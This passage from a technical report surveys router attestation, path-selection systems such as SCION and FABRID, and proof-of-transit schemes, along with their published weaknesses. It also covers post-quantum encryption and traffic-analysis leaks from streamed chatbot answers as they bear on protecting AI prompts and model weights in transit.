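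The same clustering makes grades fall together. In *Illuminating Router Vendor Diversity Within Providers and Along Network Paths*, Albakour, Gasser and colleagues (2023) point out that a flaw in one manufacturer's routers can hit particular networks and paths disproportionately. They identified manufacturers from routers' replies to nine simple probes. *Exploring the Internet's Router Vendor Diversity*, an Internet Society article by one of the researchers, reports their results from one day's route measurements, which numbered more than 7.6 million. Cisco made about 49 per cent of the identified router interfaces, Juniper 29 per cent and Huawei 12 per cent. Around 90 per cent of paths showed routers from only one or two manufacturers, and nine combinations of manufacturers accounted for 70 per cent of paths.

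The researchers could identify only 56 per cent of the routers, so many paths probably include more manufacturers than they found. But the three-path column in the table still understates the risk of sudden failure. If B, C and E all come from the same manufacturer, a newly published flaw could lower all three grades at once. The hard rule would then stop the traffic entirely, even without an attack. An operator who wants a dependable second route should build it from another manufacturer's routers.

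### Weaknesses the draft admits

Birkholz and colleagues list several weaknesses of their design. One is that Flex-Algo announces the colour of every link to the whole network, so a compromised router can see that its neighbours are bypassing it. The attacker learns that the verifier has detected a problem, and can erase traces or move to another router before the operator investigates. The announcements also show the attacker which routers still carry the sensitive traffic.

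A successful attack on the verifier is more serious. An attacker who controls the verifier's signing key can give the compromised router B affirming grades and mark C as contraindicated. Under either rule, A then sends all the sensitive traffic through B, and every signature is valid. Without Trusted Path Routing, the attacker would have seen only the traffic that happened to pass through B. Routers can limit the damage by refusing certain claims from a given verifier, but this requires another source for those claims.

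The router also stores the verifier's package, and the draft warns that operators must tightly control who can write to it. Someone who overwrites the package with random data cannot forge a good grade, because the signature check would fail. But the router's neighbours would then treat it as ungraded and remove its links from the topology. The operator would lose capacity, or the whole service if no other route qualifies.

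The fresh quote in the passport covers only measurements the router has placed in TPM registers, so a router can still pass every re-authentication after an attacker takes over one of its running programs.

Flex-Algo adds another risk. If routers announce competing definitions for the same number, the definition with the highest priority wins. Psenak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who takes over a legitimate router can announce a false definition, and that authentication cannot prevent this. If the false definition had the highest priority and left out the restriction to affirmed links, the other routers would calculate routes through B while its grade was still a warning. The attacker would not need to compromise the verifier.

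The routers also have to rely on each other for the colours. Only the two routers on a link see the stamped passports, and the others see only the resulting colour. A compromised router with affirming grades can therefore give a link a trusted colour even if the neighbour at the other end has no such grades.

### Choosing paths across several operators

A prompt usually crosses several operators' networks on its way to a data centre, but Flex-Algo calculates paths within one network area at a time. On the ordinary internet, each operator decides where to send a packet next, and the sender cannot choose the route.

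SCION is an alternative internet architecture that gives senders this choice. *SCION Control Plane* (de Kater, Rustignoli and Hitz, 2026) describes how the network discovers paths and offers them to the sender's device, which picks one. The sender writes the chosen path into each packet as a list of the points where the packet enters and leaves each operator's network, and the routers at those points follow the list. In April 2026, the public SCION network offered a median of 204 paths to each of the 98 networks reachable from ETH Zurich (Zaschke, 2026, *SCION*). Many of these paths presumably share routers, so they aren't 204 independent chances of finding one that qualifies.

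SCION alone doesn't tell the sender what equipment lies inside each network. Krähenbühl, Wyss and colleagues (2023), in *FABRID*, extended it to do so. Each operator publishes signed policies about its internal routes, such as "all routers on this route come from manufacturer 1". SCION distributes the policies along with the paths. The sender's software discards paths through operators that the sender doesn't trust, then compares the remaining policies with the sender's own requirements. A path is acceptable if every router that fits the operator's policy P also fits the sender's policy Q:

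for every router r, P(r) → Q(r).

Suppose the sender requires routers from manufacturer 1 or 2, running version 5 or later of some critical program. A route passes if its policy guarantees manufacturer 1 and version 6. A route whose policy guarantees only manufacturer 1 fails, even if all its routers run version 6, because the operator hasn't committed to a version. No algorithm can decide for every possible pair of policies whether the route's policy meets the sender's requirements, but the researchers expect real policies to be simple. Their policy language describes manufacturers and software versions. It has no built-in terms for trustworthiness tiers, though it allows new attributes.

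After choosing a path, the sender adds a 16-bit number to the packet for each operator along the way, except its own. Each number identifies one of that operator's policies, and the sender encrypts it so that only that operator can read it. The operator's border router then picks any internal route that satisfies the policy, so the operator can rearrange its network without publishing a map. If no path qualifies, the sender can refuse to send or accept a lesser path. A model owner can therefore set one rule for weights and another for status checks.

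Attestation is optional in FABRID. An operator may let a third party collect quotes from its routers and sign a statement that the operator's policies are true. This proves that a suitable route exists inside the network, but not that the operator uses it for a given packet. The researchers therefore assume that the operators on the path are honest, though possibly careless. A sender who trusts none of these operators gains nothing from the scheme.

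Operators may also be unwilling to publish the most useful facts. In the researchers' survey of 46 people who knew about routing and security, more than 60 per cent said they would pay their provider extra for control over properties such as jurisdiction or manufacturer. About 40 per cent wanted to know which firmware and software the routers run, but most of the six respondents from internet providers were reluctant to reveal it. Such a small group is weak evidence about the industry, but the result points to a real difficulty because a router's TPM measures its software.

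The researchers tested the parts of FABRID separately:

- On SCIONLab, a worldwide test network, they sent one packet per second along a five-hop path for a minute. Round trips took 114 ms on average by default and 70 ms when the sender selected a low-delay policy. The two internal routes were simulated, and the test involved no attested property. It shows that an operator's router can act on the sender's choice.
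- A sender generated 3.29 gigabits per second on one processor core, for packets with 1,000 bytes of content crossing four networks. At this rate, one core would need about 40 minutes to send a terabyte of weights, and speed grows in proportion to the number of cores.
- A border router forwarded 14.62 gigabits per second per core, and 160 with sixteen cores, which filled all its links. This was about 17 per cent slower than the same system without policies.
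- A Cisco router with a TPM took about 2.4 seconds to return its register values. A verifier can query many routers in parallel, so checking a whole network could take only seconds.

Given these figures, it is hard to object to FABRID on performance grounds. It is still unknown whether operators would publish truthful policies, and no laboratory test could determine this.

| | Trusted Path Routing | SCION | FABRID |
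|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the path | the operator's routers | the sender | the sender |
| Reach | one operator's network | several operators | several operators |
| Finest choice | single links | border crossings between networks | internal routes with stated properties |
| Router attestation | required | none | optional |
| Stage | expired draft | commercial use | research prototype |

Krähenbühl and colleagues suggest that an operator could use Trusted Path Routing internally to keep the promises it makes to senders through FABRID.

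### Deployments

No operator appears to have publicly reported using Trusted Path Routing or FABRID for customers' traffic. SCION is in commercial use, mostly in Switzerland. The SCION Association (2025), which promotes the technology, reports that the Swiss National Bank and more than 300 commercial banks use a SCION-based finance network that transfers more than 300 billion Swiss francs a day. The network fully replaced its predecessor in September 2024.

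In *SCION for the Swiss Finance Sector*, Dorn (2026), speaking for the payments operator SIX, lists the banks' reasons for adopting SCION as outages, the approaching end of the old network's life, the need to connect through several providers, and the demands of instant payments. These reasons have little to do with compromised routers. APNIC's *SCION* (2026) describes adoption in certain countries and industries, such as banking and healthcare, but little growth beyond them. The Swiss network is good evidence that institutions will pay to choose their paths, but weak evidence of demand for attested paths.

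In March 2025, engineers at the IETF considered a broader effort called Network Attestation for Secured Forwarding. Its supporters gave the example of a bank sending data between Sion and Geneva. The shortest route crosses France, which Swiss banking rules may not allow, so the bank would want evidence that its data took the longer route through Switzerland. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), 55 participants favoured creating a working group and 45 opposed it, but only 34 supported the proposed charter and 57 opposed it. The problem seemed intractable to 52 participants and tractable to 47. The responsible director advised the supporters to do as much as possible in the existing attestation group first, and noted that they still had to say who would implement the result. The IETF marked the effort as concluded that May.

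Work continues in CASTOR, an EU research project that runs from October 2024 to September 2027, according to the University of Murcia's *International projects portfolio*. The project aims to compute paths based on routers' attested trust properties, across different manufacturers' equipment and different operators' networks, and to test this in four use cases, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database.

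## Proving which path the packets took

Choosing a trusted route does not prove that the packets followed it. A misconfigured or compromised router can send them elsewhere, and the customer sees only that they arrived. A customer who cares about the path may want evidence for three separate claims:

- **The routers on the planned path are sound.** Attestation provides evidence for this.
- **The packets passed through those routers.** Proof of transit provides evidence for this, by having each router leave a cryptographic mark on the packet.
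- **The packets went nowhere else, and neither did any copies.** Engineers call this non-transit, and no mark on a packet can prove it.

Non-transit matters most for secrecy, because a spy needs only a copy.

### Adding up shares

*Proof of Transit* (Brockners, Bhandari and colleagues, 2020) uses Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret so that nobody can recover it without enough of the pieces. Three points determine a quadratic curve, just as two points determine a line. A controller picks a secret quadratic curve and gives each of three routers one point on it. All three points are needed to recover the curve's constant term.

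Their worked example fits the trusted route A–C–E–D from the previous section. Router A starts the proof, C, E and D hold the points, and D also checks the result. All arithmetic is modulo 53, which means that only the remainder after division by 53 counts. The secret curve is

P(x) = 3x² + 3x + 10,

so the secret is 10. If the routers used only this curve, every packet would carry the same numbers and an attacker could reuse them. The scheme therefore adds a second curve,

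Q(x) = 10x² + 7x + R,

where R is a random number that A picks for each packet and writes into it. Each router adds L × (P(x) + Q(x)) to a running total in the packet. The controller chooses the fixed multipliers L so that the three contributions add up to the constant term of P + Q. For a packet with R = 45, the routers calculate:

| Router | x | P(x) | Q(x) | L | Adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
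| C | 2 | 28 | 46 | 21 | 17 | 17 |
| E | 4 | 17 | 21 | 48 | 22 | 39 |
| D | 5 | 47 | 12 | 38 | 16 | 2 |

C, for example, computes 21 × (28 + 46) = 1,554, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 53. D expects the secret plus the random number, 10 + 45 = 55, which leaves 2, so the packet passes. If the packet had skipped E, the total would have been 17 + 16 = 33, and D would have rejected it. With a prime as small as 53, a random guess would succeed once in 53 attempts, so real routers would use numbers of up to 64 bits.

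A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so a packet that visited E before C would also pass. Brockners and colleagues offer a variant in which neighbouring routers mask the numbers with shared keys, so that visiting them in the wrong order gives the wrong total. The proof also doesn't depend on the packet's contents, so an attacker can take the numbers from one packet, attach them to another and drop the original. The draft suggests computing R from the packet with a secret key to prevent this, but leaves the fix to a future version.

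### Skipping a router

The scheme failed its security review. In *Secdir last call review of draft-ietf-sfc-proof-of-transit-08*, Huitema objected that Shamir's method is safe only if the participants reveal the secret once, while the draft reuses the same shares across packets. He showed how to exploit this reuse in the IETF mailing-list exchange that followed in September 2021.

Each router's contribution has the form d = L(V + R), where L and V never change. An eavesdropper who knows the prime and sees the running total before and after E, for two packets, can solve for both:

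L = (d₂ − d₁) / (R₂ − R₁) and V = d₁/L − R₁.

Huitema's message has the first fraction upside down, but the attack works. In the example, E adds 22 when R is 45 and 38 when R is 10. From these values, the attacker uses division modulo 53 to find L = 48 and V = 46. For a new packet with R = 20, the attacker computes 48 × (46 + 20) ≡ 41 (mod 53), adds 41 to the total and bypasses E.

Brockners proposed requiring encryption on the links to and from each router. Huitema replied that a router's two neighbours would still see the totals, so they could collude to bypass the router between them. Brockners and colleagues never published a revised version, and the draft has expired. *What's (Not) Validating Network Paths* (2018), a survey of path-validation protocols, had already warned that formal security proofs were not keeping pace with new designs.

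### Keyed hashes

Two later designs use message authentication codes, which are short tags that nobody can compute without a secret key. Both are for SRv6, a technique in which a packet carries a list of the points it must visit.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SRv6 Path Verification*, chain the tags together. Each router replaces the tag in the packet with

new tag = MAC(router's key, old tag ‖ next address ‖ sequence number).

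This resembles extending a TPM register, but with a secret key at every step. Skipping a router or changing the order gives a different final tag, and the sequence number lets the exit reject replays. The draft suggests that a controller could compute the expected tag for each route in advance. But if the sequence number changes with every packet, so does the tag, and the exit has to recompute it with every router's key.

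*Segment Routing over IPv6 (SRv6) Proof of Transit* (Iannone and Fressancourt, 2024) gives most of the work to the first router, which computes a tag over the list of stops and encrypts it once for each router on the path. Each router removes one layer of encryption, and the exit router checks the tag that remains. This is meant to prove the order of the stops as well as the stops themselves. However, AES-CTR, one of the ciphers the paper suggests, encrypts by adding a stream of key bits to the data. Layers added this way can be removed in any order, so an operator who needs proof of order should choose a different cipher.

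| | Secret sharing | Chained tags | Layered encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at each router | one multiplication and a few additions | one keyed tag | one decryption |
| Heaviest work | spread evenly | at the exit | at the entrance |
| Proves order | only with masks | yes | depends on the cipher |
| Two colluding routers can skip one between them | yes | only if routers share a key | no |

The condition on chained tags comes from Antoine Fressancourt (2025), who read an early version of the rival draft as using one key for the whole path. With a shared key, two cooperating routers could compute the tags of every router between them. Yang replied that each router could have its own key, and the formula in the June 2026 version uses one key per router.

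In all three designs, anyone who holds the secrets needed to check a proof can also forge one. An operator that runs the controller could produce valid proofs for packets that never took the route. These schemes can help an honest operator find faults and compromised routers, but they don't protect a customer from a dishonest operator.

Measurements of overhead are scarce. In *SDNsec* (2016), a design for data-centre networks, the exit switches report an 8-byte tag for each packet to a controller, which recomputes it. An eight-core processor could check 17 million packets per second. *SDNsec* estimates that 69 such processors could check all the traffic of a data centre with 80,000 hosts, and that the reports would add about 1.6 per cent to the traffic. Yang and colleagues publish no timings. In the AES version of their scheme, each router performs four AES encryptions per packet, and the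 proof takes up 36 bytes if it includes a full sequence number. That is about 4 per cent of an 850-byte packet, the average size assumed in *SDNsec*.

### Why no such scheme proves non-transit

Suppose router E sends a copy of every packet to an attacker and forwards the original as usual. E still adds its share or tag once, so D receives the same bits as it would have without the copy. D cannot tell that E copied the packets, however strong the cryptography is.

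Tapping a fibre-optic cable is even simpler, because the tap diverts a little of the light and leaves the packet unchanged, so it needs no key. Link encryption such as MACsec would hide the packet's addresses from the eavesdropper, but the proof of transit would still be valid and the customer would not learn of the tap.

The scheme also cannot detect an extra device that handles the original packet and passes the proof on unchanged. Brockners and colleagues call such devices stealth nodes and accept this limitation. Bryant (2021), in *Last Call Review of draft-ietf-sfc-proof-of-transit-08*, called it a "key vulnerability" because some operators have a contractual duty to keep traffic away from certain equipment. He suggested also checking the packet's hop counter, which every router lowers by one. That would catch an accidental detour through another router, but an attacker could still hide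 a detour in a tunnel, which wraps the packet in another one and leaves the inner counter unchanged. A tap doesn't change the counter either.

### How far attested software helps

Liu (2024), in *NASR Use Case and Requirements*, argues that proof of transit can support an inference about non-transit. If a packet passed through devices C, E and D, and all three behaved exactly as expected, it should not have gone anywhere else. Attestation makes it more plausible that the devices behaved as expected, but Liu accepts that the inference weakens as they become less secure.

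Attestation can show that E started approved software and not a version modified to copy packets, but the approved software may be able to copy them too. Routers commonly can mirror traffic to another port, which engineers use to diagnose faults, and some must support lawful interception by the police. When a participant in a 2025 IETF meeting raised interception, the answer was that attestation can show that a router is doing what it is supposed to do, including interception if that is one of its intended functions. A router with affirming grades may therefore be copying the customer's traffic on its operator's instructions.

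The customer needs to know how E is configured as well as which software it runs. A verifier can compare a hash of the configuration with an approved value, but someone must first establish that the approved configuration copies no traffic. This is difficult on a large router with thousands of settings. Critics of attested paths objected that nobody had found a way to check a configuration against the routing behaviour it produces. Supporters replied on an IETF wiki that simpler routing platforms and automated configuration can solve this. They said some operators had already done so, without naming any, and that one supporter was working on a prototype.

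Isolating the software that handles packets would narrow the gap further. *Network Services Anomalies in NFV* (Zoure, 2022) describes AuditBox, a system that runs the entire code of each network function, such as a firewall, inside Intel's SGX enclaves. This makes it harder for someone who controls the machine to alter the processing. But packets still enter and leave the enclave through hardware that the machine's owner controls, and the owner can copy them there. Zoure suggests putting only the verification code in the enclave to reduce overhead, but the forwarding code would then lose the enclave's protection.

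The attested router must also be the one that made the tag. If an attacker copies E's transit key to another device, that device can produce E's tags while the real E still passes attestation. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the key in hardware and releasing it only to a router that passes attestation.

### The NASR proposal

The IETF's NASR effort, mentioned in the previous section, tried to combine attestation with proof of transit. *Network Attestation for Secured foRwarding (NASR) Architecture* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) describes a design in which a customer sends its requirements to the operator, whose software chooses suitable routers. Before the customer uses the path, a verifier appraises evidence from the whole of it. Once traffic is flowing, proofs of transit reveal packets that leave the agreed route.

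The main example was a Swiss bank. In *Use Cases*, Lopez, Chen and Wang's slides for the March 2025 meeting, the bank has three requirements for traffic from Sion to Geneva: the route must stay in Switzerland, a banking association must have certified the equipment, and the equipment must support a particular encryption algorithm. The verifier approves a packet that takes the longer Swiss route and issues a warning if it takes the shortest route, through France.

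The warning arrives after the packet has crossed France. Liu acknowledges that this may be too late for sensitive data, and leaves prevention to a later stage of the work. Approval also doesn't establish that the data stayed out of France, because a router in Lausanne could send a copy there while the original continued to Geneva with a valid proof. A router's attestation doesn't show that the router is in Switzerland, so the bank has to rely on the operator or an auditor for that.

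The same slides describe a customer that trains large AI models and wants a path on which its data cannot leak or go abroad. Liu and Richardson promised the meeting "No traffic detour, thus no leakage (even encrypted)" in *Problem Statement and Proposed Architecture*. But the draft charter in the IETF chairs' slides placed proof of non-transit out of scope, and without such proof nobody can promise that data hasn't leaked.

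Participants at the meeting pressed the supporters on several points:

- **Need.** Critics asked which laws actually require control over the route, and why a VPN would not do. The supporters answered that a VPN does not control the path, and named the EU's GDPR and later German and Chinese laws. The GDPR articles they cited govern transfers of personal data to other countries. The supporters did not explain whether encrypted packets passing through a country count as such a transfer.
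- **Overlap.** Other IETF groups already worked on attestation and proof of transit. The supporters replied that nobody was working on the combination.
- **Cost.** They said that an SRv6 implementation had shown the cryptographic cost to be very limited, but the minutes record no figures.
- **Scope.** Some feared that preferred paths would fragment the internet. The charter ruled out deployment on the public internet and began with networks under a single operator. This invited another question, which the supporters answered on the wiki: why would an operator need transit proofs for traffic that never leaves its own network? They replied that a compromised router can give false information to ordinary management tools, and that auditors need authentic records.

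The reply about audits is persuasive for an operator checking its own routers, but less persuasive for the bank, because the operator could forge the proofs.

The chairs then polled the room:

| Proposition | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants understand the problem | 58 | 37 | 5 |
| The problem is tractable | 47 | 52 | 10 |
| The IETF is the right place to solve it | 84 | 11 | 6 |
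| The IETF should create a working group | 55 | 45 | 7 |
| The proposed charter is acceptable | 34 | 57 | 14 |

The IETF works by rough consensus, so a 55 to 45 majority was not enough to create a group. The responsible director wanted the supporters to clarify what such a system can prove and whether existing attestation methods are enough to verify a router's code.

Liu and colleagues' architecture draft expired in September 2025, a few months after the IETF closed the effort. Work on proof of transit has continued separately. Iannone and Fressancourt (2025) presented SPOT, an SRv6 version of proof of transit, in *Demo* at a networking conference in Paris that December. Yang and colleagues' draft is still active, but no IETF working group has adopted it, and it will expire on 29 December 2026 unless renewed.

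## What an attested path adds to encryption

Choosing and proving a path is wasted effort if it makes no difference which routers handle encrypted packets. Internet engineers have mostly assumed that it makes none. The Internet Society's *Network Attestation for Secure Routing* (2025), a notice for the IETF's March 2025 meeting on attested paths, acknowledges that people usually rely on end-to-end encryption for confidentiality and ignore the path. The argument for ignoring it has four premises:

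- The two endpoints encrypt the content, and no router between them has the key.
- The encryption will hold for as long as the content has to stay secret.
- Whatever routers can still see, such as packet sizes and timing, is harmless.
- No law restricts where encrypted packets may travel.

If all four are true, a hostile router learns nothing of value. Each fails in some cases, but changing the endpoints usually does more to fix the problem than changing the path.

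### Where the encryption ends

Many online services sit behind a content delivery company such as Cloudflare, which typically decrypts traffic from the user's browser and encrypts it again for the service's own server. A prompt sent this way is readable on a machine that neither the user nor the AI company runs, and attesting the routers on either side of that machine would not change this. The user's software can avoid the problem by encrypting the prompt so that only the inference server can decrypt it, but the user must still decide whether to trust that server.

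### Recording now to decrypt later

An encrypted connection begins with a key exchange, in which the two ends agree on a secret key by sending each other messages that anyone may see. They then use the key to encrypt the data with a symmetric cipher such as AES. A spy who records both the key exchange and the encrypted data can decrypt the data later if they can solve the mathematical problem behind the exchange, because the solution reveals the key.

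A large enough quantum computer could break the RSA and elliptic-curve methods that most key exchanges have relied on. No existing quantum computer can do this, but adversaries can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it when one can, a strategy that Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) calls "harvest-now-decrypt-later". The US National Security Agency (NSA) believes that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

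The danger depends on how long the content stays sensitive. Weights uploaded in December 2026 might be useful to a thief for five years, so a recording of the upload is dangerous if anyone breaks the key exchange before December 2031. A conversation about an inherited disease could stay sensitive for fifty years. Cloudflare (2026) reported in April that one research group had estimated that breaking a common elliptic curve would take only 10,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. It also reported that an IBM executive could not rule out attacks on high-value targets as early as 2029, when the weights in this example would still be useful.

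Post-quantum key exchange replaces the vulnerable mathematical problems with ones that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently, while the symmetric cipher can stay. The algorithms that the NSA considers quantum-resistant include AES-256 for encrypting data and ML-KEM-1024 for establishing keys (Stern, 2026). The ML-KEM-1024 messages total about 3 kilobytes, whether the connection carries a short prompt or a terabyte of weights.

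Path control addresses the same threat by trying to prevent the recording. The Internet Society's notice gives the example of a sender who wants to be certain that nobody copies the data for later decryption. Attested routers cannot provide that certainty, because neither attestation nor proof of transit can rule out copies. They can only reduce the number of places where a spy could record the traffic. Post-quantum key exchange protects the content wherever it is recorded, and it requires changes only at the two endpoints.

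Post-quantum encryption is also much more widely deployed. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of browser connections to Cloudflare already use it. The certificates that identify the server still rely on older methods, but forging one in 2032 would not help someone decrypt traffic recorded in 2026, because it would not reveal the key agreed at the time. The connection between Cloudflare and its customers' own servers is a bigger gap. Only 18 per cent of those servers support post-quantum cryptography, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. A prompt can therefore leave the browser with post-quantum protection and lose it between Cloudflare and the customer's server.

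### The December 2026 statement

Quantum computers are no longer the only reason to worry about older key exchanges. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

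They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders cannot work out which recordings are at risk. They also did not say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. The weaknesses are probably in key exchange, digital signatures or both, because the recommended remedy is the post-quantum standards, which replace those but not symmetric ciphers. IBTimes UK reported that Cloudflare's chief executive, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that systems using RSA or elliptic curves could be vulnerable. The US agencies involved have not said that either is broken.

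If the weaknesses affect signatures, they also affect attested routing, because a router's quote and a verifier's result are both signed messages. Upgrading the routers could be slow. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the NSA's warning that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. An operator might have to replace a router to change its TPM's signing algorithm, whereas an endpoint can often switch to a new key exchange with a software update.

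Path control has one advantage over encryption, which is that it only has to work during transmission, whereas encryption has to hold for as long as the data must stay secret. If an attested route kept a spy from recording an upload in 2026, forging that route's signatures in 2032 would not let the spy recover the upload.

This would matter if the post-quantum algorithms failed too. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the company said ML-KEM is still one of the strongest algorithms available, but that the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the family of problems ML-KEM depends on. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic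 weaknesses* describes a new attack on a version of AES, a symmetric cipher, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither result threatens a system in use, but a model owner who needs ten years of secrecy has a reason to want a second layer of protection.

An attested path could add protection in case a spy records a key exchange and breaks it, though there are cheaper options. The sender can combine two key exchanges based on unrelated mathematics, so that a spy has to break both. Two companies that already know each other can also have a courier deliver a symmetric key, which leaves no key exchange to record.

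### What packet sizes and timing reveal

Chatbots usually stream an answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Common encryption methods hide the text but preserve its length:

size of encrypted message = size of text + a constant.

If the constant is 100 bytes, messages of 104, 105 and 103 bytes contain pieces of 4, 5 and 3 bytes. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes earlier work in which Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess whole sentences from such sequences of lengths.

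McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, instead tried to identify a conversation's topic. They used a language model to generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one to the model under test 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted answers. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

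They repeated this for 28 commercially available models. Their score measures how well a classifier finds the target conversations without false alarms, with 100 per cent for a perfect classifier and, by their account, about 50 for random guessing. The best classifier scored above 97 per cent on 17 of the models and 71 per cent on the most resistant one. Sizes revealed much more than timing.

Such scores come from a test in which the target topic was common. McDonald and Bar Or also projected results for a more realistic case, in which about one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that a spy could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. This estimate is fragile, because for several models the projected share of correct alarms falls from 100 per cent to 10.5 per cent when the spy tries to find half of the conversations. A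 single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated conversations would produce this drop, which suggests that the test was about that size. It was too small to show that a classifier makes no mistakes in 10,000 conversations. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. The experiment shows that topics leak, but it does not show that a government could pick out dissidents from a whole country's traffic without accusing many other people.

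They also tested three defences. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model on which the defences worked unusually badly.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random-length text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | larger messages |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | text appears in bursts |
| Inserting fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | typically two to three times the traffic |

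On most of the other models they tried, grouping five or more tokens together removed most of the risk. They also judged that random padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, even though the score remains high.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and collected all their main results before any provider fixed the problem. OpenAI and xAI had fixed it by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding, which Cloudflare had already adopted after Weiss and colleagues' work. Other providers declined to act or never replied.

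Later work covers more kinds of information. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, mention an attack, NetEcho, that reconstructs both prompts and answers from encrypted traffic. For their own experiment, they collected 60,000 conversations with ten small open models on their own server, using 60 prompts in six categories such as summarising, coding and mathematics. A classifier given only the answers' traffic identified the category of prompts absent from its training data 67 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. Another classifier identified which model was answering about 96 per cent of the time.

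They also recorded teams of two to five AI agents working on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and fixing bugs. A classifier identified the kind of task about 86 per cent of the time from the whole team's traffic, and 67 or 78 per cent of the time from one agent's traffic, depending on how the team was organised. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the classifier was given the possible kinds of task in advance and the start and end of each conversation, and the server sent each piece of text separately. Commercial services with padding should leak less.

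### Padding or path control

Attested routers see the same packet sizes and timing as any other routers. A router whose approved software records traffic statistics, as many operators' routers do for billing and fault-finding, still receives affirming grades. Path control can keep this information only from routers outside the trusted topology.

The most likely observers are outside the attested path. McDonald and Bar Or have in mind an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. An operator's trusted topology begins where packets enter its network, and by then traffic from the café has already crossed the Wi-Fi and usually the user's internet provider. Padding works against all of these observers, and the AI company can add it without anyone else's cooperation.

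A defence has to disguise the timing of messages as well as their size. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all size information from the agents' traffic, the classifier still identified the task 54 to 59 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. A stronger defence sends messages of a fixed size on a fixed schedule. For example, a server could send answers in thirty-second blocks, with 1,000 bytes every tenth of a second and random data filling unused space. Each block would total 300 kilobytes, about as much as a small photograph, and each piece of text would be delayed by a tenth of a second at most. Observers would learn only how many blocks the answer took. The extra data would add up for a service with many millions of users, which may be why providers have preferred weaker padding.

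A provider can also send each answer in one piece instead of streaming it. This hides the timing of the answer's parts but not its length, and the user has to wait for the full answer. Length alone is a weaker clue. Using only the total amount of traffic, Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier identified the prompt's category 37 per cent of the time.

Neither padding nor an attested path hides the fact that a user is contacting an AI company.

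### Where the law lets data go

At the March 2025 meeting, the case for attested paths came to depend largely on regulation. According to the IETF minutes, participants found the technical requirements unpersuasive but thought regulatory requirements might be persuasive if supporters presented them clearly.

A rule about where data may go is different from a requirement to prove where it went. A bank can obey a rule that its data must stay in Switzerland without being able to prove it. It can also prove the route of most packets even though a copy sent abroad breaks the rule. Attested routers can help only by providing evidence of the route. The company still has to find out whether the rule covers encrypted packets in transit, which route would comply, and what evidence the regulator would accept.

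For an AI service, the server's location usually matters more than the route. A prompt sent over domestic routers to a data centre abroad still leaves the country, however good the routers' grades are. The GDPR articles listed on the IETF wiki apply much more clearly to a foreign server that decrypts the prompt than to a foreign router that forwards it.

If a rule does cover transit, the company needs to control the route, either by contracting with an operator whose cables stay inside the country or by choosing the operators itself through SCION. Attestation doesn't confirm where the routers are, so in both cases the company needs the operator's records or an auditor's inspection.

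Keeping traffic within the home country also places it under that country's interception laws. Attestation does not protect against such interception, because a router that copies packets under a court order keeps its affirming grades. The customer's choice of route determines which countries' authorities can demand a copy of the traffic. How much they can learn from it depends on the encryption and padding.

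### Weights and answers

Encrypted weights are one large file, and the sender can fill every packet. The timing of an upload then depends on the speed of the disks and the network, and the file contains no text that the timing could reveal. There seem to be no published measurements of such transfers, but an observer would at least learn when the upload happened and roughly how large the model is. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is about a terabyte. The owner can hide its exact size by padding every upload to two terabytes.

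Recording is the greater danger for weights, because one successful recording could yield the entire model. If the owner encrypts the weights with AES-256 and sends the key to the data centre over a separate connection, a spy who recorded both transfers can attack the key exchange that protected the key instead of attacking AES. The key delivery therefore needs post-quantum protection, even if nobody can break the cipher used on the weights.

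An attested path is a reasonable addition to encryption for weights. Weight uploads are rare, run between a few known sites and can wait for a trusted route, so the operator can prepare that route without upgrading its whole network. The attested path would guard against a post-quantum algorithm failing while the weights are still valuable.

Streamed answers reach users over access networks that no AI company can attest. Their sizes and timing also reveal more than those of weight transfers, and some answers stay sensitive for longer than any model stays competitive. Post-quantum key exchange and padding protect the answers from observers on every network they cross, so an attested path through one of those networks adds little.

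## Sending inference requests only to attested machines

Post-quantum encryption and padding protect a prompt until it reaches the server that decrypts it. Some AI services use attestation to decide which servers can decrypt prompts. The user's device checks a server's attestation evidence and encrypts the prompt so that only that server can read it. The load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, cannot read the prompts it forwards. If it sends a prompt to a server that the device has not approved, that server cannot read it either, so the user gets no answer but the prompt is not exposed.

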